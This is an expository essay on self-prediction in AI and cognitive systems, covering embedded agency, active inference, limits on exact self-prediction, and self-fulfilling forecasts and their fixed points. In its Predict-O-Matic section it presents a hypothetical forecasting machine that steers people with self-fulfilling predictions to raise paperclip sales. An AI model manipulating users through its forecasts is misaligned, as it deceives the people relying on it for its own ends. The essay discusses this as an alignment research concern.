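# Self-modelling and the division of a predictive model into self and world

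## How a predictor becomes part of what it predicts

A predictive model is whatever a system uses to forecast what it will observe. Sometimes the forecaster hardly affects the outcome. A weather model's forecast, for example, doesn't change whether a storm arrives. But many systems partly determine what they will observe through their own actions. A robot that forecasts the next image from its camera also moves the camera, and a trading program that forecasts prices also buys and sells. The forecasts of such systems have to account for their own behaviour, so each system becomes one of the things in its own model.

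Researchers in artificial intelligence, decision theory and neuroscience have all run into three questions: whether a system's model of itself can be accurate, what happens when a system's forecast about itself changes what it does, and how a system should divide its model between itself, which it controls, and the rest of the world, most of which it doesn't control. A *world-model* is whatever a system uses to predict its future observations. A *self-model* is the part of the world-model that represents the system itself, including what it will do. *Self-prediction* means assigning probabilities to one's own future actions.

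### The loop of action and observation

Most formal treatments start from a loop. At each step the system takes an action, its surroundings return an observation, and both go into the *history*, the record of all actions and observations so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each history. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper from Google, uses this loop, with a numerical reward accompanying each observation.

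Write h for the history so far, a for the next action and o for the observation that follows it. The rules of probability split any forecast of the next turn into two factors:

P(a, o | h) = P(a | h) × P(o | h, a)

The factor P(o | h, a) is an *environment model*, which predicts observations given actions. P(a | h) is an *agent model*, which predicts actions given what has happened so far. Their product is a *joint model*, which predicts the actions and observations that will actually occur. A chess program that searches through possible moves can work with just the environment model, because it needs to know what would follow each move but not how likely it is to make that move. A system that computes P(a | h) for its own actions is predicting itself.

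Robotics has working examples of each. *Action Images* (2026) describes robot world-models as typically taking the current state and a set of actions as input and predicting future states, which makes them environment models. *Unifying Embodied Foundation Models via a Model-to-Policy Formulation* (2026) contrasts "vision-language-action" models, which go straight from camera images and a verbal instruction to the robot's next movements, with "world-action" models, which predict future observations and actions jointly. DreamZero, a world-action model, adapts a large video generator so that a single network predicts both the coming video frames and the movements that go with them. The robot then carries out the predicted movements.

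A much smaller machine shows what self-prediction is worth. It watches two lamps, one on the left and one on the right. Once a second the machine's own motor switches one of the lamps on or off, and a fair coin decides the state of the other. Nobody tells the machine which is which. Suppose the motor happens to alternate: on, off, on, off. Information theorists score a predictor in bits, so that an outcome to which it gave probability 1/2 costs one bit and an outcome to which it gave probability 1 costs nothing. The coin's lamp costs every predictor one bit a second, and nothing can bring that down. The motor's lamp costs a second bit if the machine treats its own movements as one more random process, and nothing if it forecasts them. A forecast of its own behaviour saves this machine exactly one bit a second. (Finding out which lamp it controls is a separate and harder problem.)

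### Outside the world and inside it

For a long time theorists of rational action could mostly ignore self-prediction, because their models put the agent outside the world it acts on. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain what this leaves out through two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He is clever enough to hold in his head every game it might turn out to be, and he never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She has no controller, and her choice of action is itself a fact about that world.

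Alexei is a *dualistic agent*, one that stands outside its environment and interacts with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. The standard mathematical version is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner. AIXI considers every program that could turn a sequence of actions into a sequence of observations and rewards, gives shorter programs more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Actions enter the formula only as inputs to those programs. AIXI works out its later actions by maximising again at each future step, so it doesn't need to assign probabilities to its own actions. It also can't appear in any of the worlds it considers, because every program it considers is computable and AIXI isn't.

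Emmy is an *embedded agent*, a physical part of the environment she models and acts on. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of such agents: they lack well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about themselves and improve themselves, and they are made of the same sort of parts as everything else. These features overlap a good deal. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear which outputs are the agent's own. An agent smaller than its environment also can't have a complete model of it, which limits any self-model as well.

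Meulemans and colleagues think that having a self-model isn't enough to make a system embedded. A system could keep one set of hypotheses about its own policy and another about its environment, and never use evidence about one to update the other. They call such a system "decoupled", their word for dualistic. Their embedded agent has hypotheses about whole universes, each of which includes the agent, and it updates them on its own actions as well as on what it observes, so facts about itself become evidence about the world. If it finds itself cooperating, and a second machine from the same factory is working next door, it raises its estimate that the neighbour cooperates too. The agent still doesn't face Emmy's full predicament, because it takes turns with its environment, one action and then one percept, and so has the clearly defined channels for action and perception that Emmy lacks.

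### Acting on one's own inputs

The simplest reason to include the self in the model is that actions change later inputs. When an animal turns its head, its whole visual field shifts, so a predictor that can't anticipate the turn will get the next image wrong, even if its model of the room is accurate.

Steven Byrnes takes the thought further in *Intuitive Self-Models*, a series of eight essays on how the brain comes to represent itself. He assumes that the cortex runs a predictive learning algorithm, which builds models, compares their forecasts with incoming data and revises them when they fail. A baby who often sees cars first acquires a concept of a car, because the concept helps to forecast what certain patches of the visual field will do next. The algorithm then learns to forecast when the concept itself will become active, and the baby comes to expect cars when looking at a street.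 For a purely passive observer, a model of the outside world would be enough, since only something outside could activate the concept. But people also think of cars because it occurs to them to go for a drive, or because cars make them anxious, and predicting those thoughts takes a model of what is going on in their own heads. Byrnes therefore argues that any system with a general predictive learner and a capacity for self-generated action, including control of attention as well as muscles, is under pressure to model both its body and its own thinking.

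A reader of the essays noticed the weakest step in this argument. It's clear why a brain should forecast its next visual input, but less obvious why it should forecast the next activation of one of its own concepts, since worrying about cars doesn't bring any cars into view. Another reader answered that the brain may simply be wired so that a cluster of neurons learns to anticipate whatever signals reach it, and can't tell whether a signal began in the eye or elsewhere in the brain. The argument needs this hypothesis about the cortex to reach as far as Byrnes wants. Without it, predictive learning still favours a model of the agent's movements, because movements alter the data, but it favours a model of the agent's worries only to the extent that they lead to movements.

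When asked "why do you think some invertebrates likely have intuitive self models", Byrnes answered that octopuses plan flexibly, and so presumably have predictive learning and an incentive to build self-models. This is a weaker claim than saying that octopuses have self-models, because an incentive to capture a pattern doesn't guarantee that the algorithm captures it.

### Other predictors in the world

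A system may also have to predict itself because others are predicting it. For example, when two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends, the second driver decides whether to give way based on what they expect the first to do. To predict the second driver, the first must therefore estimate what the second expects. If the second driver predicts well, that estimate will be close to a prediction of the first driver's own behaviour.

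Meulemans and colleagues consider this the main reason to give up decoupled agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its policy towards whatever earned reward in the past, works best when the environment doesn't change. Other learners do change, and part of what they learn about is the system itself. Earlier methods tried to account for this by estimating how one agent's actions would affect another's learning, but they often assumed that the other agent wasn't making the same estimate in return. If it is, each agent has to predict the other's predictions about it, and so on without end. Meulemans and colleagues try to deal with this regress by having each agent use a single model to predict both itself and its surroundings.

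They also say that self-knowledge helps an agent predict other agents that resemble it, even if those agents know nothing about it. Agents often resemble one another, either because they have a common origin, as with several AI systems that run on the same base model, or because they have separately arrived at similar solutions to a similar task.

How much a system needs to model itself depends on the other agents around it. If they have settled habits, the system can predict them from a statistical record of their behaviour, without modelling what they expect. But that record goes out of date when the system changes its own policy, because the other agents adjust to the change. A predictor that has left itself out of its model can't anticipate this adjustment.

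### Movement as a prediction

Both arguments so far treat an action and the forecast of it as separate. Active inference, a theory of the brain associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, removes this distinction. A brain that works by reducing prediction error can either revise the prediction to fit the input or act so that the input fits the prediction.

Adams, Shipp and Friston (2012), in *Predictions not commands*, apply this to the motor system. In the conventional account, the brain computes the muscle commands that would produce a desired sensory state and passes a copy to a second model, which forecasts the resulting sensations. Adams and colleagues propose that motor cortex instead sends down a prediction of proprioceptive input, the signals from muscles and joints about position and stretch. Circuits in the spinal cord compare this prediction with the actual signals. If the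 arm isn't in the predicted position, the mismatch excites motor neurons, and the muscle contracts and moves the arm until the mismatch is gone. This is the same kind of reflex arc that produces the knee-jerk, with its target set by a prediction. In *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics*, the process begins more abstractly, with a person's belief that they will make a certain movement. The brain turns this belief, level by level, into detailed predictions that the reflexes fulfil.

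Action fulfils only some predictions. *Active inference and speech motor control* contrasts auditory and proprioceptive predictions. When a speaker's voice doesn't sound as predicted, perceptual inference reduces the auditory error by revising the estimate. When the muscles aren't as predicted, the proprioceptive prediction stays the same and the muscles move to match it. A lamp machine of this kind would predict that the left lamp will be on, and if the motor controls that lamp, the motor would turn it on. No reflex connects the machine to the coin, so the machine could only revise a prediction that depends on the coin.

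If the theory is right, an agent with a body has to predict itself, because it moves by predicting its own movements. Adams and colleagues offer anatomical evidence for this. Fibres that descend from motor cortex start in the deep layers, spread out widely and end on cells with NMDA receptors. In these respects they resemble the backward connections of the visual system, which carry predictions on the predictive account, more than the strongly driving connections one would expect for commands. This supports the theory, but anatomy alone can't establish what a signal means. *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics* calls the descending prediction a target or set point for the reflex, and a thermostat also has a set point without predicting anything. The signal would be a prediction in the full sense if it came from the same model that the brain uses to forecast everything else.

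Some recent robots are designed to make their own predictions come true through movement, as in active inference. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes systems in which a video model first generates a possible future, and a second module then works out which movements lead from the current image to the predicted one.

### Does the predictor have to know which part is itself?

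These arguments give a predictor reason to forecast its own behaviour, but none shows that it must identify what it is forecasting as itself. Users of the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum debated whether it must in 2019. Abram Demski had published a short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, about a forecasting machine whose forecasts begin to interfere with events. Two days later, John_Maxwell (2019) argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that such a machine would have no self-awareness by default, and offered the prize for a crisp account of how it could still go wrong.

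Maxwell's "dualist" machine differs slightly from the dualistic agent of *Embedded Agency*, because its world-model may well contain the machine itself, as a box on a desk whose forecasts tend to be right. The machine just treats that box like any other object. Maxwell reasoned that a learning algorithm given data about itself would look for patterns in them as it would in any data, and that singling out one object as "me" would take extra code. Maxwell compared the machine to a budding neuroscientist, who has a brain but must learn about brains by observation like everyone else.

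Evan Hubinger (evhub) objected that training favours simple models. Once a predictor has a detailed model of the box, it stores the same information twice, in the machinery that makes its predictions and in its description of the box. A simpler model would use one set of machinery for both, which according to Hubinger is the identification Maxwell thought unlikely. Maxwell replied that a compression program has no advantage when compressing its own source code. Hubinger answered that training produces nearly all of the predictive machinery in a modern neural network, so the pressure towards simplicity applies to that machinery as well. I think Hubinger is right about the duplication, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow. In Maxwell's own example, one can use a single description for every stapler in the office without supposing that they are all the same stapler. A network could likewise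 reuse its machinery to predict the box and still contain nothing that marks the box as itself.

Lukas Finnveden asked how the machine learns. If it trains on a fixed set of past situations and outcomes, its forecasts can't affect the outcomes that score them, so training doesn't favour a model that represents itself. If it issues forecasts to the world and training scores them against what happens next, a model that takes account of its own influence will score better, and training will select for it. Maxwell accepted this but said the second setup sounded more like reinforcement learning than the design in the post, so much of the disagreement had come from having different machines in mind.

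A machine without self-awareness can still run into the trouble in Demski's story, as a small model by Vanessa Kosoy shows. If the machine predicts A, then A follows 99 percent of the time; if it predicts B, then B always follows. The machine's model leaves out this influence and treats each round as independent, with a fixed chance of A. The machine estimates that chance from experience and predicts A or B at random with the estimated probabilities. If it predicts B half the time, B happens 50.5 percent of the time, so its estimate for B rises and it predicts B more often. Eventually it predicts B every time and is always right. It has reached a *fixed point*, a prediction that remains correct once its own effect on events is counted, without having a self-model.

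The prize winner, a commenter called Bunthut, challenged the idea that treating oneself as a black box is harmless. Suppose the machine has a crude theory of the box on the desk, which is the machine itself. The theory is only that the box makes self-fulfilling forecasts and chooses the one that leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks how likely their digital records are to last a century. That depends on how well they look after the records, which depends on what the box tells them. The machine predicts that such a box would give the lowest self-fulfilling probability, since people with insecure files buy more paper and paperclips. It gives that answer, which turns out to be correct, so the crude theory is accurate because the machine used it.

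In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell agreed that a much blander theory of the box could be enough: "its predictions always seem to come true". A machine that holds this theory may keep revising its predicted future until the parts agree. In that prediction, it will change the box's forecast to match events, then change events to match the forecast, and may continue until it reaches a fixed point. The same can happen with any other predictor the machine trusts, so two machines, each well informed about the other but ignorant of itself, could together produce the same effect. When questioned, Maxwell conceded that the process might stall, because a change that fixes one part of the prediction can make another part worse.

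Philosophers have a version of this dispute. Jakob Hohwy and John Michael treat the self as one more set of hidden causes, like tables and other people, that the brain models in order to predict its sensations. A post on the philosophy blog iCog objects that we have a kind of access to ourselves that we don't have to anything else. Someone who sees their own hand reach for a mug in a mirror may take it for another person's, but they can't make that mistake when they feel the reach through their own muscles. This seems right to me, but the reason may simply be that the nerves in an arm only carry information about that arm. A predictor could use that information without any concept of a self.

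The two lamps show when a channel of that kind would start to matter. As long as the motor alternates, a machine that has only noticed a blinking lamp predicts as well as one that has identified the lamp as its own. Both have a loss of one bit a second, all of it from the coin, and no amount of training on prediction alone would separate them. If a calculation inside the machine then makes the motor break its pattern, the record of past blinking gives no warning. A predictor can use the calculation to foresee the break only if it can read the calculation and has connected it with the right lamp, and only if the calculation finishes before the forecast is due. The calculation won't finish in time in a machine that makes its forecasts first and uses them to decide what to do.

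## The limits of exact self-prediction

The machine with two lamps can predict its own motor perfectly as long as the motor alternates, because the rule is short and takes almost no time to apply. Self-prediction is harder for most systems. A system may have too little memory for a full account of itself and its surroundings. Even with enough memory, it may be unable to work out what it will do before it does it. If it plans ahead, it also has to consider its own later choices, and the possibilities multiply quickly. These limits depend on different assumptions and leave different kinds of self-prediction possible, though people often treat them as one.

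### Fitting the world into a part of it

Suppose a predictor has n bits of memory and the rest of its world has m bits. The predictor can be in 2^n states, while the whole world, including the predictor, can be in 2^(n+m). To have a separate internal state for each state of the world, the predictor would need 2^m times as many states as it has. With 10 bits inside and 20 outside, each internal state has to cover about a million states of the world on average. Adding memory doesn't reduce this shortfall, because each new bit is also part of the world and doubles the number of states of both. Turning some of the surroundings into memory would reduce it, but it would disappear only once nothing was left outside the predictor.

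This count assumes that any state of the memory can occur together with any state of the surroundings. If the outside bits were always copies of bits in memory, n bits would be enough. The count also applies only to a predictor that must distinguish every possible state. For example, a row of a million lamps has 2^1,000,000 possible states, but "all off" completely describes one of them.

Thomas Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved more generally that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The proof depends on the system containing something besides the observer. Two states of the system can then differ outside the observer while the observer's own state is the same in both. Anything the observer has measured must be reflected in its own state, so it can't tell these two states apart. The theorem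 holds in classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance plays a part. The observer may still know many facts about the whole system exactly, and a second observer outside the system may be able to distinguish states that the first can't.

*Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (2024) examines whether an observer can overcome this limit by measuring itself more carefully. It uses a simple model of classical particles in which an observer can directly read only some of its own variables, such as its positions. In one example, the unknown momentum of one of the observer's particles disturbs the object being measured. The observer can use another of its particles to measure that momentum, but the second particle's own momentum is also unknown, so the uncertainty moves to the second particle.

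In a sequel, *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) give some of these observers full access to their own physical state. Such an observer can still learn at most half of an object's variables if it has only partial information about the starting state of the system it measures with. Observers in the model generally face tighter limits when they predict the future than when they infer the past. If a measurement has to give the same result when repeated, a limit remains even for observers with full access to themselves. These limits come from how the model's particles can interact, so unlike Breuer's, they might not hold under other laws of physics.

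### A complete description of oneself

None of this stops a program from containing a complete description of its own code. That may sound impossible, since a program that prints its own text seems to need a copy of the text plus some instructions for printing it, which would make it longer than itself. The solution is to use one stored text twice. The same trick works in English:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

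A program can be written to print an exact copy of its own text. Programmers call such a program a *quine*. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, generalises the idea. It says that for any computable procedure f(p, x) that takes the text of a program p and an input x, there is a program e that outputs f(e, x) on every input x. A program can therefore obtain its full text and do anything computable with it, such as count its characters, look for errors or run it. Demski and Garrabrant use quining to write down an agent and a universe whose source codes refer to each other.

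The recursion theorem is consistent with the counting argument because a program's text stays fixed while its memory changes. A description of the text needn't list every state that the running program and its surroundings might reach. The text and the input determine those states, but working them out takes computation. Having the text also doesn't answer every question about it. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (2016) uses a generalised form of Cantor's theorem, by which a system with more than one property can't express all its own properties. A finite system with k states has 2^k sets of states, each corresponding to a property, so it always has more properties than states to express them with.

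### Predicting a decision before making it

Even a system with a complete description of itself has to work out what it will do. In *A Turing test for free will*, a paper on why people feel free, Seth Lloyd (2013) asks whether any general method can work this out faster than the system itself. Lloyd treats a decider as a program that takes a yes-or-no problem and answers yes, answers no, or runs forever. If the deciders and problems are numbered, f(d, k) is the result of giving problem k to decider d. When deciders have unlimited time, no program can compute f in every case. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

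Real decisions usually have deadlines, so Lloyd then gives each decider a limit of T steps, which may depend on the length of the problem, and counts a failure to answer in time as a no. *Free agency and determinism* (2021), which restates the argument, points out that a program can now predict every decision by running the decider for T steps and reporting the result. But Lloyd rules out a general predictor that always finishes within the deadline.

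Suppose all deciders that answer within T steps are numbered, and a predictor can always forecast their answers within T steps. Someone could use it to build a decider g that takes a number k, predicts what decider k will answer to problem k, and gives the opposite answer. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so g also meets the deadline and must have its own number. When g is given that number, it gives the opposite of what the predictor forecasts for it, so the predictor is wrong. Any predictor that is always right must therefore take more than T steps in some cases. Lloyd takes this argument from Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, who also showed that the number of steps needed to compute g grows no faster than T². The same reasoning applies to a decider that answers questions about its own decisions, and Lloyd concludes that simulating oneself is less efficient than just making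 the decision.

The proof supports this conclusion only for some decisions. If a program counts to a billion and then answers yes, anyone who reads it can predict the answer at once, and so could the program if it inspected its own text before starting to count. Lloyd gives the human example of studying the menu at a Santa Fe restaurant for a long time and then always ordering the chile rellenos, as Lloyd's wife knew in advance. The theorem is also about steps rather than seconds, so an outside computer with faster hardware may reach the answer first.

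The diagonal argument also does not rule out approximate prediction. Lloyd accepts that a predictor may sometimes be wrong, and that better predictors can fail less and less often. For each predictor, the argument constructs one troublesome case, but it does not estimate how often such cases arise among the decisions a system actually faces.

### Questions about one's own answer

Lloyd's time limit matters only because computation takes time. David Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, found a limit that remains even with unlimited computing power. Wolpert starts from the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. A device has a setup X(u), which covers its programming and the question put to it, and a conclusion Y(u), which is yes or no. Both are functions of the history u, because the device is part of the universe. The device *infers* a quantity Γ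 if the following holds:

for every possible value γ there is a setup x such that, in every history u with X(u) = x, Y(u) is yes exactly when Γ(u) = γ

A device can infer a quantity if, for each question about that quantity, some way of setting up the device guarantees a correct answer. Wolpert proves that for any quantity, some possible device can infer it, but no device can infer its own conclusion. Suppose the lamp machine answers questions with the lamp that its motor controls, lit for yes and dark for no, and someone asks it whether that lamp will be dark. Either answer will be wrong, so telling the machine the correct answer in advance doesn't help.

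Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows every force and position and can therefore calculate the whole future. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) argues that even this intellect would answer some questions about the physical world incorrectly. The argument starts with all the states of the universe at eleven o'clock in which the intellect is thinking "yes". The laws of physics carry these forward to a set of states at noon, called V. Before eleven, the intellect is asked whether the universe at noon will be outside V, and it must answer at eleven. If it answers yes, it is wrong, because the universe will be inside V. If it answers no, and the laws are deterministic and reversible, it is also wrong, because the universe will be outside V.

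Wolpert also proves that two devices can't infer each other if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. If Bob is asked whether Alice will answer yes, and Alice is asked whether Bob will answer no, they can't both be right, because Bob is right only if their answers match and Alice only if they differ. So at most one of the two drivers approaching a narrow bridge can be an infallible predictor of the other, provided they are independent in this sense. A stricter result applies to full emulation, in which one device can impose any setup on another and infer what it would conclude. No two devices can fully emulate each other, whether or not they are independent.

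These theorems apply even when a device answers after the event or the question concerns the past, so they have little to do with speed. But they depend on a demanding standard of success, under which a device that is wrong in one history out of a billion doesn't count as inferring anything, even if it would be an excellent predictor for every practical purpose. Wolpert adds that people often care only about particular quantities, which a suitable device may always infer correctly. Wolpert has also extended the theory to devices that are only probably right, with a bound on the product of two devices' error probabilities that resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. That bound concerns what a pair of devices can do jointly, so it doesn't prevent a single system from forecasting its own ordinary behaviour well.

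Wolpert rejects an older and stronger claim, that a prediction about a person's future can never account for the effect of the person learning it. Engineers who design adaptive controllers routinely allow for such effects. The machine cannot answer the lamp question correctly because giving an answer makes that answer false, but other predictions can affect what they predict and still come true.

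### Planning over one's own choices

Planning requires further computation, because the results of an action now depend on what the planner does later. Suppose a planner has four possible actions at each step and looks 20 steps ahead. There are 4^20 sequences of actions, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that evaluates a billion sequences a second would need about 18 minutes to evaluate them all. If each action can also lead to either of two observations, there are 8^20 possible histories, or about 1.15 billion billion, and the same computer would need about 36 years.

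AIXI's maximisation at each future step is an exhaustive search of this kind. The planner can work backwards from the last action. It finds the best last action for every history that could precede it, uses these results to find the best action one step earlier, and continues back to the present. It therefore has to work out what it would do in an enormous number of situations that will never arise.

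If the planner could predict its later choices, it wouldn't have to search through them. In the example with two observations, it would compare its four possible first actions, and after each one only the observations would branch. That leaves 4 × 2^20 histories, or about 4.2 million, which the computer could check in a few thousandths of a second. The quality of the plan would then depend on how accurately the planner predicted its later choices.

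### Simulations within simulations

Exact self-prediction can also lead to a regress. Suppose that, before choosing an action, a system exactly simulates itself making that choice. The simulated system has to run a simulation too, and so on. Suppose also that an exact simulation takes at least as many steps as the process it copies. If the whole decision takes C steps, the system spends at least C steps on the simulation and at least one more acting on the result. C would then have to be at least C + 1, which is impossible for any finite number.

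The regress ends if each simulated self has a smaller problem than the one simulating it. A planner with 20 steps left can simulate itself with 19 steps left, then 18, until there is no later choice to consider. The recursion in AIXI's formula ends for this reason, though it takes the exponential amount of computation described above.

*What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) offers another way around the limit, proving that a universe can contain a computer that simulates the entire universe, including the computer itself. The proof assumes that a computer program could calculate how the universe evolves, and that the universe can contain a general-purpose computer whose memory can always grow. Kleene's theorem then shows that the required program exists. The simulation contains a copy of the computer running a second simulation, which contains a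 third, and so on without end.

The computer never has to complete this infinite series, because each simulation eventually lags behind the world that contains it. Suppose each runs ten times slower than the world containing it. After 1,000 seconds, the first simulation has reached its 100th second, the second its 10th and the third its first. Computers work in discrete steps, so at any moment only finitely many simulations have begun. The delay also makes such self-simulation useless for forecasting, since the original reaches each event before its copy does. Wolpert leaves open whether the physics of our universe permits such a computer.

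### What rougher self-models give up

A system can avoid these impossibility results by modelling itself less exactly. The simplest way is to group many states together and track only the group. Lloyd points out that a computer's operating system has to allocate memory and processing time to itself as well as to other programs. This requires a rough estimate of how much it uses, but not a forecast of each of its decisions. Similarly, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) proposes a self-modelling framework in which agents with limited resources can evaluate the value of having more.

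Grouping states also reduces the computation needed for planning. If 1,000 groups captured everything relevant to the future, a planner with four actions could work backwards through 20 steps with 80,000 evaluations, because histories that lead to the same group would share one calculation. Factored models, which track separate variables and what each depends on, can reduce the computation further. But a model that groups states treats all the states in a group alike. If the lamp machine's model records only whether the motor last switched the lamp on or off, it loses no predictive information while the motor alternates. If the motor's next move instead depends on a stored bit that the model leaves out, and that bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the machine can predict the move no better than chance, and loses a full bit of predictive information every second.

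A system can also predict what a process will achieve without following the steps. A programmer who writes a sorting program knows that a list of names will come out in alphabetical order before knowing which name will be first. Likewise, a route planner may know that it will choose the shortest road before finding out which road that is. Lloyd's time limit doesn't apply to this kind of knowledge because the system hasn't predicted the particular decision. But the system also can't learn from it what it will see along the way. To use this knowledge, the system has to combine an abstract model of itself with more detailed models of the same world. Demski and Garrabrant list moving between such levels of description as an open problem.

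A system can assign probabilities to its future actions instead of predicting them with certainty. This may lose little information about ordinary behaviour, but it can lose all of it in the cases used in the impossibility proofs. If a motor is rigged to do whichever of two actions the machine has just rated less likely, the machine can do no better than give each a probability of one half, for a log loss of one bit each time. Small errors also compound when a planner relies on forecasts of its own later actions. If each forecast has an independent 99 percent chance of being right, a sequence of 20 will be entirely right about 82 percent of the time. At 90 percent each, that falls to 12 percent.

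## Predictions that change what they predict

A motor rigged to do whichever action the machine has just rated less likely is a mechanical version of an old puzzle about free will, in which a forecaster tells a contrary person which of two buttons they will press, and the person presses the other one. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) reduces the puzzle to two conditions. The forecast P reaches the person before they act, and their action A is always the opposite of a forecast that reaches them. A correct forecast requires P = A, but A = not-P, so the forecaster would need P = not-P, which is impossible. An onlooker who says nothing can still predict the button, because then the first condition fails. Neither condition requires a human being. A program that outputs 1 when it receives 0, and 0 when it receives 1, meets the second condition, and a system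 that consults its own forecasts before acting meets the first without being told anything.

Takács traces this argument to two papers that Karl Popper published in 1950, but Rummens and Cuypers find different arguments there. Popper argued that a predictor can't describe its own act of describing or hold enough information about itself. He also argued that it can't foresee whether it will later be able to answer a question about its own consistency of the kind Kurt Gödel showed to be undecidable. Rummens and Cuypers reply to this last point that a predictor could be built to return an error message to every mathematical question, which would make its response easy to foresee.

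They credit the contrary agent to Michael Scriven, who described it explicitly in 1965, and before that to Donald MacKay, whose papers from 1960 onwards contain it implicitly. MacKay wrote about what he called the logical indeterminacy of a free choice. Suppose brains are deterministic and a scientist has correctly worked out what someone will choose. If that person believes the forecast, their brain is no longer in the state the scientist calculated it from. The scientist can allow for this change, but the corrected forecast applies only if the person believes it. MacKay concluded that no forecast of a choice is one the chooser must accept regardless of whether they believe it, even if everyone else can be certain of it.

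### Forecasts as a map

Suppose a forecaster announces that an event has probability p, and let f(p) be the event's probability after the announcement. The forecast is accurate if f(p) = p, so a scientist who corrects a forecast for the effect of someone believing it is looking for a fixed point of f. If nobody reacts to forecasts, f(p) is the same for every p, and that value is the only accurate forecast.

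For the contrary person, f(p) is 1 when p is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The sentence "my probability for this sentence is below one half" gives the same function. If a reasoner assigns it probability 0.3, the sentence is true and the correct probability is 1. Assigning 0.7, or exactly 0.5, makes it false, so the correct probability is 0. No p satisfies f(p) = p, because the graph of f jumps from above the diagonal to below it at p = 1/2.

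In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, since any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954. Let f(p) be the probability of an event once the forecast p is published. An accurate public forecast always exists if f is *continuous*, meaning that its graph has no jumps. The difference f(p) − p is at least zero at p = 0 and at most zero at p = 1, so it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and that p is an accurate forecast. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of many probabilities at once.

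An accurate forecast can exist even for a very contrary person, provided their chance of acting varies continuously with the forecast. Suppose they are certain to press the button if the forecast is below 0.49 and certain not to if it is above 0.51, and their chance of pressing falls linearly in between. A forecast of 0.5 is then accurate. But if a forecaster announces 0.501, the true chance is 0.45. Announcing 0.45 raises the chance to 1, announcing 1 lowers it to 0, and further corrections alternate between 0 and 1. The theorem guarantees that an accurate forecast exists, but not that a forecaster will find it by correcting their mistakes.

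How reasonable the assumption is depends on who reacts. Simon was interested in election forecasts, and an electorate contains many people with different thresholds, so a slightly different forecast changes only a few votes. A single machine with a sharp threshold really does jump. The theorem is therefore more comforting to pollsters than to someone who wants a machine to predict itself. (A theoretical device called a reflective oracle gets round the difficulty by answering at random exactly where the jump occurs.)

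### Three depositors and a leap

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. As *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts, his illustration was an imaginary run on a bank. A very small bank is enough to show how such prophecies behave. Suppose it has three depositors and fails if at least two of them withdraw their money. A newspaper announces the probability p that the bank will fail, and each depositor then independently withdraws with probability p. Exactly two withdraw with probability 3p²(1 − p), and all three with probability p³, so

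f(p) = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

Setting f(p) = p and collecting terms gives p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so the newspaper's forecast is accurate if it announces 0, 1/2 or 1. At 0, nobody withdraws and the bank survives. At 1/2, the bank fails half the time. At 1, everybody withdraws and the bank fails.

These forecasts differ in what happens when the newspaper is slightly off. Near a fixed point, an error of size d in the forecast produces an error of about d × f′(p) in the result, where f′(p) is the slope of the curve. The slope here is 6p(1 − p), which is 0 at both ends and 3/2 in the middle, so small errors almost disappear near 0 and 1 and grow by half near 1/2. If the newspaper starts at 0.4 and always announces the probability that its last forecast produced, its forecasts fall to 0.352, 0.284, 0.197, 0.101, 0.028 and 0.002. If it starts at 0.6, they rise to 0.998 in the same six steps.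 The fixed points at 0 and 1 *attract*, and the one at 1/2 *repels*. A fixed point attracts if the slope there is between −1 and 1, and repels if the slope is outside that range. The contrary person's fixed point at 0.5 had a slope of −50, so it repels.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves described a case that falls exactly on the boundary. Bob stands at the edge of a chasm, trying to find the courage to leap across. His chance of success equals whatever probability he gives to succeeding, so the map is f(p) = p, with a slope of 1 everywhere. Every probability is a fixed point, and none of them attracts or repels, so Bob's confidence stays wherever it starts.

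If accuracy means matching the actual chance, it gives Bob no reason to prefer one probability to another. If it means being close to what happens, it favors the two extremes, since Bob will turn out exactly right if he is certain of success or certain of failure. But it gives him no reason to prefer one extreme to the other, and those are the two probabilities that matter most to him. Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, defend accuracy as the basic aim of belief against cases like this one. Wanting to survive does give Bob a reason to be confident, and some decision theorists treat choosing a fixed point for such reasons as a kind of action.

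### Which fixed point a predictor reaches

The machine in Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* answers questions from people who act on its answers. An intern worries that several answers to the same question might each come true if given, so the machine must somehow pick one. A mathematician points out that its learning rule only moves its outputs towards what it has observed. Its forecasts may settle on a self-fulfilling answer, but they could equally cycle or wander forever. An economist compares the machine's parts to traders in a prediction market, who can profit by causing events that the others did not foresee. Demski doesn't declare any of them right in the story.

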